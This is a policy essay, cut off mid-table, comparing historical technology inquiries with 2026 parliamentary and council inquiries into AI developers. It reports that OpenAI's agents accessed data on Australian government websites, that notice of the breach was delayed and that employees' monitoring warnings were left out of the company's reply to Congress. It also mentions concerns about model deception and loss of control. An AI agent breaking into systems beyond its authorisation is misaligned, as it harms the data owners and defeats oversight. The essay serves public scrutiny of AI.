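An inquiry is stronger if it can compel people to give evidence, publish what it learns, delay the activity it is examining, and require the government to reply. Under the UK Parliament's *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister can set up an inquiry when "particular events" have caused, or could cause, public concern. Section 21 lets the chair summon witnesses and demand documents, or objects for testing. The public can normally follow the hearings and see the evidence. However, the minister or the chair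 can restrict access, for example to prevent harm from releasing commercially sensitive information, and an AI developer would probably ask for such a restriction.

The Act gives an inquiry no power to halt the activity it is examining. A member of the House of Lords explained in a debate (Parallel Parliament, *Public Inquiries*, 2025) that ministers must respond to a report but need not accept its recommendations or give detailed reasons for rejecting them. A Lords committee called this the main reason inquiries fail, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise failure to follow up on public inquiry recommendations*.

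Inquiries are also slow. The Institute for Government calculates that those launched since 1990 have taken just over three years on average. Statutory inquiries that finished in the five years before February 2025 took nearly five years on average, according to the UK's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025).

The five cases below, in which governments examined new technologies, include inquiries, a consultation and a permanent advisory agency. It helps to know who started each one, what information it brought out, whether it could stop anything, how long it took and what changed.

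### Atomic energy

The United States developed the atomic bomb in what President Roosevelt called "absolute secrecy". Most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know what it was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

The government itself decided how to end the secrecy. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, were writing to each other about a public report by March 1944, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2017). General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, commissioned it from the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The army released the report on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and the basic physics of the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum.

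In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth wrote that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed. He did not expect most of them to understand how the bomb worked, so he wrote for scientists and engineers who could explain it to others.

Historians have questioned how much openness the Smyth Report created. Alex Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) describes a delicate balance between openness and secrecy. The report established what people could discuss and the point beyond which discussion became a crime. Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that the report also distorted the bomb's history. Much of the physics was already public, while the chemistry and engineering were still secret, so readers got the impression that physicists had built the bomb almost alone.

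The public debate came too late to affect the use of the bomb, but it affected who controlled atomic energy afterwards. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold the top posts, and a House committee at first gave it one day of hearings. Scientists from the project campaigned against the bill, and a Senate committee under Brien McMahon then took evidence for several months. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed an act that put five civilian commissioners in charge and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee them.

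Civilian control brought little openness. The same act made almost all information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. A small group of legislators could learn what the commission was doing, but they worked largely in private and became strong supporters of the industry they oversaw.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked researchers to pause certain experiments voluntarily. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded,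 with four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4).

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Some Harvard biologists had objected to the plan, and a local newspaper had published an exposé. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

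The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, picked local residents, including a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor and two doctors, and explained his choice in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of biologists because they were the ones who disagreed and most had "preconceived views on the subject".

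The board could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports but could not compel them to answer. In December it recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards. On 7 February 1977, seven and a half months after the first hearing, the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, voted for it although he had wanted a ban.

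The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded its work. Laboratories also had to monitor whether their bacteria survived in workers' bodies and report unusual illnesses. A city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. Violators could be fined $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The ordinance banned the most hazardous experiments.

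Cambridge kept adapting its oversight. The council revived the review board in 1980 to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*), and the city committee still exists. Cambridge Day credits the ordinance for the city's biotechnology boom. The rules clearly did not keep companies away, though companies might have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT.

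But a local ban did not stop researchers from working elsewhere. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert and his colleagues took an experiment with the human insulin gene, which required P4 containment, to a British government laboratory at Porton Down.

### Did Asilomar open the debate or narrow it?

Berg and other organisers have presented Asilomar as a model of openness. The scientists warned about the dangers of their own work before anyone had been hurt, paused it and let journalists attend the meeting. Without their warning, the councillors in Cambridge might never have heard of recombinant DNA.

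The historian Susan Wright argues that the meeting narrowed the debate. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. That left laboratory accidents, on which biologists could claim special authority. Most of the people deciding whether the research was safe enough also wanted to do it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. Berg replied that the participants had only a few days and could not have agreed on anything if they had tried to settle every ethical question.

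James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request for a pause, came to believe that the scientists had frightened people for no good reason. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. But nobody could have known this in 1975, and the precautions may have prevented some accidents.

The Cambridge records support both Berg and Wright. Scientists' public warnings gave ordinary residents the chance to examine the research. Yet Sullivan asked the residents only whether P3 experiments might harm public health in the city, and the first document he told them to review was the NIH decision that had grown out of Asilomar. The residents could demand stricter safeguards, but their task did not include asking who should profit from genetic engineering or how it should be used.

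### Human embryo research

The first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. IVF also made it possible to study human embryos in a laboratory, which British law barely addressed. In 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a social worker and a theologian, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*. The committee invited evidence from the public and organisations but had no legal power to compel it.

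The committee's July 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point, the first trace of the future spine appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four more objected to creating embryos for research. The committee published their dissents, so readers could see which moral questions still divided the members after two years of discussion.

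After the report, in February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. Scientists and patients then campaigned for several years, and in 1990 Parliament passed an act that allowed research up to 14 days and created a regulator. The sociologist Michael Mulkay, in his history of the debate, gives much of the credit to this campaign. But Warnock said at 94 that the proposals had got through Parliament only because of the fixed 14-day limit, BioEdge reported.

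An American government report had proposed the same limit in 1979, but the limit never became US law, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*. The strength of the idea was therefore not enough to make it law; Britain also had a government willing to give Parliament time to pass it.

Warnock's committee acted unusually early. BioNews' *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* pointed out that for decades embryos survived in the laboratory for only five or six days. Researchers did not come close to the 14-day limit until 2016, so Parliament had outlawed something nobody could yet do. This is a partial exception to the Collingridge dilemma, since legislators could decide how long an embryo might be kept without knowing what researchers would discover. In 2024 the regulator recommended extending the limit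 to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

### "GM Nation?"

By the late 1990s genetically modified (GM) crops had become controversial in Britain, and protesters were destroying trial fields. In 2001 an official advisory commission recommended a national debate before the government decided whether to let farmers grow the crops commercially. The government agreed in July 2002, and the debate, called "GM Nation?", ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003.

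Anyone could attend the meetings or fill in a questionnaire. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 20,000 people took part in more than 600 meetings and that the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. The organisers knew that open meetings would attract people with strong views, so they also recruited 77 members of the public from a range of backgrounds. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject on their own and then met again.

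Most people who returned questionnaires were hostile to GM crops. Rowe and colleagues, who evaluated the debate, concluded that participants were more negative than the British public. Members of the same team tested this by putting the questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, 2005). Opinion in that sample was much more mixed, and many people were undecided.

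The organisers' best reply was that the 77 recruits became more worried about several risks as they learned more, although they were also more open than other participants to some possible benefits. The organisers concluded that greater engagement made people more doubtful. The result counts against the idea that opposition comes from ignorance, but 77 people are too few to represent the country, and the organisers had no comparison group of people who had not taken part.

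The debate had no power to stop GM crops, but companies had already agreed not to grow them commercially until the government's field trials ended. In March 2004 the government approved one type of GM maize in principle and rejected two other crops, mainly because of their effects on farmland wildlife in the trials. The company behind the maize soon withdrew it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got much of what they wanted, but Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that the debate had influenced policy.

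### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members were tired of relying on the president's experts to judge the president's own programmes. Six Republicans and six Democrats, half from each chamber, oversaw it. Most studies began with a request from a committee chair. OTA staff worked with outside specialists and set out the likely effects of different choices without telling Congress which to make. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* counts about 750 reports and other publications. The agency normally gave its reports to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*.

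The OTA's board could subpoena documents and witnesses, but the agency could not delay a project or make Congress act on its findings. Some critics complained that its studies, which could take 18 months or more, arrived after Congress had decided.

Others accused the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) of bias. In 1984 it published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought President Reagan's planned missile shield was very unlikely to protect the country completely. The conservative Heritage Foundation said that OTA staff had set out to discredit the plan. The agency's director asked three experts to review the study, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered them opponents of missile defence too.

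When Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, they wanted to cut Congress's own budget, including the roughly $22 million a year spent on the Office of Technology Assessment. Ron Packard, the Republican who argued in the House for closing the agency, called its work "invaluable" but said other agencies could do it. Its defenders replied that none of those agencies had comparable scientific staff. The Senate rejected an attempt to save it by 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described the agency as widely praised but little known to the public, which may help explain why closing it carried so little political risk.

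Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the agency by funding it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over some of the agency's work. GAO produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, but it then set up a larger science office.

### What carries over to AI

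| Case | Who started it | What came out | Power to stop the activity | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | The army, then Congress | An outline of the bomb project | None before the bomb was used | A year from Hiroshima to the act | Civilian control, with continued secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | City council | A local laboratory's plans and risks | Yes, by council vote | 7½ months | Binding rules and inspections |
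| Embryo research | UK government | Moral arguments and disagreements | Only through Parliament | 2 years to the report, 6 more to the act | A 14-day limit and a regulator |
| GM crops | Advisory commission and UK government | People's concerns about the crops | None | 6 weeks of debate | No clear effect on policy |
| OTA | Committees of Congress | Policy options and their likely effects | None | Sometimes 18 months or more per study | Advice that Congress could ignore |

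Five well-known cases can't establish a general rule, but the Cambridge case suggests that the power to delay work can partly make up for not being able to compel evidence. The review board could only request information, but the universities had good reason to cooperate because the council could keep their experiments shut down. An inquiry into an AI developer would have similar leverage if the government could delay the use of a model until the company answered. The board's work also shows that people without specialist training can produce workable rules for a technical field in months, at least when their question is narrow.

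Frontier AI development is harder to examine because it is private. The US government owned the atomic bomb project, so it could publish the Smyth Report. Governments today cannot publish information that AI companies have not given them. In Cambridge, Harvard needed a special laboratory for its recombinant DNA experiments, so opponents could object before they began, but the public cannot learn of a particular AI model from the construction of a new data centre.

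AI also changes faster. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in the two years that Warnock's committee took to report. The 14-day limit lasted because a day means the same thing whatever researchers discover. California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is just as precise, but developers keep finding ways to build a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so the threshold becomes a less reliable measure of danger each year.

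Hundreds of millions of people already use AI systems. By contrast, British farmers were not yet growing GM crops commercially in 2003, and researchers could not keep embryos alive for 14 days in 1990. Pausing a released model would disrupt the work of people uninvolved in the dispute. An unreleased model is closer to the Cambridge experiments, because a pause would mainly affect its developer.

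## Official inquiries into AI developers

Sam Altman first testified before the US Congress on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He asked senators to regulate his industry and proposed an agency that would license the most powerful models. Most of the questions were friendly, and Congress passed no licensing law. But because the hearing was on the public record, anyone could compare his proposal with his statement to another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

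In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums, where executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners talked to senators behind closed doors. Supporters thought people would speak more frankly without cameras. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that technology bosses should answer hard questions in public. The organisers published participants' written statements and, in May 2024, a policy "roadmap". The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence but left most decisions about regulation to Senate committees.

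In 2023 legislators mostly asked what AI might do in the future, but by the autumn of 2026 they could ask developers about break-ins that had already happened.

### Australia questions OpenAI

Australia's Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026, five weeks before the public heard about the Medicare breach. Petitioners on the campaign site GetUp complained that the committee was dominated by the two main political groups, Labor and the Coalition. Australian parliamentary committees can order people to attend and hand over documents, but they cannot practically enforce an order against someone in California. Altman declined to appear at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

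KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon's evidence that OpenAI had not called a minister because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed nobody might have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

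He promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future, even if it did not yet understand what had happened. The week before the hearing, the company had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, which he credited to new real-time monitoring. After documenting the Medicare breach, it had waited 29 days. But one prompt report, made when Australia was already watching closely, does not show that the company will consistently report quickly.

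Other answers were harder to verify. Kwon said only that OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to improve alignment, or how reliably its models do what people intend. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control much more capable AI, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. The committee would have needed OpenAI's records to check the new claim. It also had to rely on Anthropic's statement that a search of "hundreds of millions of transcripts" had found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

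The hearing produced an explanation, some figures and a promise, but the most detailed account of the delay came from the emails the government tabled in Parliament.

### From the committee's letter to a promised law

On 12 October, six days after questioning OpenAI, the committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, wrote to the prime minister without waiting for the final report. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a report by ABC News, their main proposals were that independent experts should have access to developers' systems and that developers should track incidents and report them to the government by clear deadlines. They also proposed that companies training frontier models in Australia should have to give the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, early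 access to them.

The government announced on 10 November that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties for companies that want to operate in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
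- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", with the Australian AI Safety Institute supplying technical expertise. The government had not yet said which companies or models the rules would cover or when they would start.

The committee then published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, with 46 recommendations. Many concern data centres, copyright or the use of AI at work. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the recommendations on frontier developers, several of which go further than the government had gone.

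| Subject | What the committee wants | What the government announced on 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access" | Companies must allow evaluation, with the degree of access undecided |
| Incident reports | Clear deadlines | "Rapid" notification |
| Use of what companies report | Regulators may not use compulsory reports to impose penalties | Officials will explore ways to protect reporting |
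| Early access to models | For Australian agencies, if a company trains frontier models in Australia | Not among the six duties |
| Training data | Developers disclose, summarise or keep records of it | Not covered |
| Continuing scrutiny | A permanent parliamentary committee on AI | Not covered |

The third row involves a trade-off. If a regulator can use a company's own report to fine it, the company has a reason to report late or vaguely. Air accident investigators face the same problem, and international rules generally stop states from using investigators' interviews with pilots for other purposes. But if reports are protected, a company could confess to serious negligence to make that negligence harder to punish. The committee tried to prevent this by letting regulators penalize what they found through their own investigations.

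It is hard to tell how much the committee changed the government's mind, because the government had promised national AI standards in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* before the committee existed. The government also commissioned a separate review by its own agencies and accepted the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November. One recommendation was to consider compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Its wording would cover an incident like the Medicare breach, which California's definition of a critical safety incident would probably exclude.

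The agencies also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it had developed did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Prosecutors would not have to show that any person meant to break into a computer, a requirement that made existing law difficult to apply in the Medicare case. Australia has had a similar offence since 2024 for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials.

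An earlier Australian inquiry suggests that the Medicare breach mattered more than the quality of the recommendations. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), a Senate committee called for a dedicated law on high-risk AI that would explicitly include large language models. It also complained about companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. By then it had decided to rely mainly on existing laws. After the breach, an announcement followed the new committee's letter by 29 days.

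None of this was law by early December. On 10 November the government was still writing the legislation (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). UA.News said in October that ministers hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

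### The United Kingdom

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It wanted to move responsibility from the organisations that use AI systems to the companies that build them, because developers can often pass on liability by contract. The government had two months to respond.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee were preparing to question AI developers, and wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 22 September. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that the MPs wanted to know whether the companies would accept compulsory testing before release and compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by models and loss of human control.

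At the hearing on 13 October, the committee first heard from four people who had worked in the industry or on its safety, among them Daniel Kokotajlo. It put their evidence to the companies next, and then questioned officials, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order helped non-specialist MPs, who could ask a company to respond to someone who knew how such companies work. But there was little time for follow-up questions, because the timetable in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) allotted each panel about an hour, or roughly fifteen minutes for each of the four companies.

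The companies disagreed about binding law. Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith wanted compulsory rules, and Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted at least some compulsory rules, starting with incident reports. Owen Larter of Google DeepMind would not endorse a legal framework and said his company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing industry regulators. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) gives the fullest account of these exchanges.

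Henry de Zoete, who directs the AI Security Institute, said that it does not approve or reject models and cannot stop a company from releasing one the institute considers dangerous. Cat Little, the senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary for the time being. Specialists already knew this, but officials had now confirmed it on the record.

MPs also obtained promises about dangerous models. Duff Gordon said that if British intelligence or the AI Security Institute warned OpenAI about a model, the company would investigate immediately and could stop training or deploying it. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that both men said their companies could not always switch off a model hosted by another company. The companies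 would decide for themselves whether the evidence was good enough.

Two of the witnesses, Sherman and Larter, had been asked a similar question in November 2023, when a House of Lords committee asked whether their companies could recall an unsafe model. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reported at the time that Sherman talked about the responsibilities of the businesses that use a model, and that Larter, who then worked for Microsoft, did not answer. A company that publishes its model's weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, cannot recall the model.

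The Commons committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, lists this problem among ten weaknesses. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a release or suspend a service. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would provide evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. The rules would apply during development, so they would cover models that a company never releases.

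The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has put more emphasis on international agreement. In November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that he would set up and chair a Cabinet committee on AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One principle would be that developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. A compact could cover American developers that a British law might not reach, but only if the United States agreed to it.

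### New York City's hearing

The New York City Council questioned AI companies on 5 October. City councils rarely examine a global industry, but many of the developers have offices in New York, and the city charter lets council committees take testimony under oath and demand documents on matters that concern the city. Kevin Dugan reported in The Wall Street Journal that the council had scheduled 14 panels with dozens of speakers.

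New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none would be acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to the Associated Press's *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026).

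Menin had reason to be annoyed, since a company that calls a risk unacceptable ought to have some idea of its size. But researchers have no agreed method for calculating the chance of a catastrophe from AI, so any number would have been one person's judgement. Dwyer also told members that OpenAI should not train models unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. A councillor could have tested this by asking to see that case for the company's newest internal model, and by asking who had reviewed it and what result would have stopped the training.

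When members asked about the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the dismissals and did not know whether they were for sharing information. A company that chooses its own witness can send someone who knows little about the most awkward subject. Summoning the decision-maker by name would avoid this, provided that person is within the inquiry's jurisdiction.

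Council members had already proposed several laws. Unlike Senator Grassley's federal bill, one would give whistleblowers part of the fines that companies pay. Others would require outside approval of AI systems used in the city or create a city-run "kill switch". A city can set conditions on what its own agencies buy, but it would struggle to switch off a model running in another state, and a federal law might override the other measures. Menin hoped the bills would become a national model.

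### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Members of Congress have mostly relied on letters and briefings. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). In September, Axios reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack.

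Companies can choose what to disclose when they answer a letter of inquiry. OpenAI's August reply to Congress left out its employees' warnings about poor monitoring. A subpoena for internal messages might have produced them. The majority party largely controls subpoenas in Congress, so the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI in October could not issue one themselves. Their party takes over the committees in January, which makes subpoenas more likely if the new chairs consider AI a priority.

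The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has stronger powers. It can demand documents and testimony from a company and take it to court if it refuses. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. The FTC may learn far more than the New York council did, but it normally keeps the evidence it collects confidential unless it brings a case or reaches a settlement, so the public may learn almost nothing from the investigation.

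### Getting answers from foreign companies

British and Australian legislators can more easily compel evidence from a person in the country than from a company abroad. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly refused to appear before a Commons committee investigating Facebook. The committee then discovered that the founder of a small American software company, which was suing Facebook, was visiting London with a set of Facebook's internal emails. It ordered him to hand them over and published about 250 pages. MPs learned more from the emails than from most of Facebook's witnesses, but the committee obtained them largely through luck.

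Foreign governments can also limit what an inquiry or its advisers see. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. In September the institute confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October it was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the British AI minister said he had been working with Washington to keep such access.

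A country can still use access to its market as leverage, as Australia plans to. This works best against a developer that wants customers or data centres there. It works less well against a company that could give up a small market, and not at all against one that sells nothing in the country but whose agent breaks into a government website from abroad. The Australian committee suggested that developers training elsewhere could satisfy its rules through the international network of AI safety institutes, so the same outside evaluation could count in several countries.

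### Expertise, performance and secrecy

Few legislators have trained a model, and a well-prepared executive can exploit their inexperience. The Joint Committee on Human Rights appointed Karen Yeung, a professor who studies law and technology, as its specialist adviser. Advisers help members understand evidence and ask better questions, but they cannot inspect a model that a company has not made available.

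Committees also use hearings to make a point in public. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Wired that he had wanted to expose the differences between the companies and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. An inquiry whose chair has already reached his conclusion may overlook evidence against it. But the companies did disagree, and the public needed to know that. Byrne's committee has also said that its new inquiry will stay open, return to unanswered questions and track whether companies keep their promises. If it does, the promises of 13 October will be more credible.

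Governments have their own reasons for secrecy. Australia published the recommendations of its review into the Medicare breach but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security. That may be a good reason, but without the report, Australians cannot judge how well their officials handled the breach, and ministers have a stake in that judgment.

### Does a closed briefing count?

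Private briefings can improve oversight, though they are not public inquiries because the public sees neither the evidence nor a report. Companies may show legislators an attack method or the abilities of an unreleased model that they could not safely describe in public. At one House hearing, the subcommittee's chair mentioned earlier round tables and briefings with leading AI laboratories, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Members who had attended could ask more informed questions at the hearing.

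Private briefings are a danger if they replace public ones. A company can give a reassuring account to legislators who lack the knowledge to challenge it, and no outside expert can point out what is missing. Legislators who learn something alarming may also feel bound not to repeat it. Voters then cannot judge how well legislators use what they know, as happened with the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy.

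The Insight Forums were partly public. Outsiders could read the participants' statements and the senators' conclusions but not the discussion, so they could not tell which executives had argued against a rule or how senators had weighed the objections.

Private advice can also become public evidence. The AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that this was highly uncertain. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee within days of receiving it and asked the institute to publish it. MPs and outside researchers could then examine the warning he had received, including the uncertainty the institute had stressed.

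## Citizens' assemblies: what people conclude when they are given time and evidence

In five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Poll respondents usually have a few seconds to think and no new evidence to consider. In a citizens' assembly, a much smaller group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, spends several days hearing evidence, discussing it and making recommendations.

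Political scientists call selection by lot "sortition". Ancient Athens filled most public offices this way, and many countries still pick juries by lot. By November 2021 the OECD had counted almost 600 modern assemblies, according to *AI governance* by DemNext, an organisation that promotes them.

### From the invitation to the official reply

Organisers begin by inviting people at random, usually by post. For a European Commission panel on democracy in autumn 2026, recruiters instead went door to door in randomly selected places in all 27 member states, according to the Commission's *Shaping the future of democracy in Europe*. Those interested enter a second draw, which organisers balance so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. DemNext's *Before the assembly* advises organisers to pay members and help with childcare. Otherwise, people who can't afford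 to give up several weekends will stay away.

The organisers then choose experts and campaigners to give evidence, often with help from an advisory group that includes people on different sides. DemNext recommends letting members pick some of the speakers. Members question the speakers and talk in groups of about ten, each with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating. The groups draft recommendations, and the whole assembly amends them and votes. Some assemblies adopt only recommendations that win a large majority, such as 80%. Finally, the authority that set up the assembly replies, ideally explaining why it rejected any of the recommendations.

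### How well 150 people represent a country

Pollsters calculate the margin of error for a simple random sample as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people and p is the share who hold a view. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split (p = 0.5). In that case, it is 8 percentage points for 150 people, about 13 for a panel of 60, and about 3 for a poll of 1,000.

No citizens' assembly is a simple random sample, because most people decline the invitation. When the UK Parliament's climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households in 2019, someone volunteered from about 6% of them. Suppose half of a country is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to accept. Two-thirds of the volunteers would then be worried, which overstates the true share by 17 points. That is about twice the margin of error for a random sample of 150 people, and sending more invitations would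 not reduce it.

Balancing the group by age or education corrects for self-selection only to the extent that worry about AI varies with age or education. The British climate assembly also balanced its members by how concerned they were about climate change, which is a better remedy. But worried people who give up several weekends to take part may still differ from worried people who don't.

An assembly's votes are a poor guide to what the public thinks now, because members have heard evidence that the rest of the public has not. The votes are a better guide to what a similar group might conclude after the same discussion.

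### Deliberative polls and open consultations

The American political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to measure how discussion changes opinion. Researchers ask a random sample the same questions before and after the discussion, and participants do not have to agree on any recommendations. In 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%. The researchers also questioned voters who did not attend, so they could separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news.

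Anyone can take part in an open online consultation. The European Commission runs one alongside its panels, as iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* explains, and panels can draw on ideas from the online debate. Open consultations reach more people than panels do, but they tend to attract those with strong views, as happened in Britain's "GM Nation?" debate.

Companies have used all of these methods. When a company runs the exercise, it usually chooses the question and decides what to do with the answers.

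### Panels organised for the public

| Exercise | Organiser | Participants | Subject |
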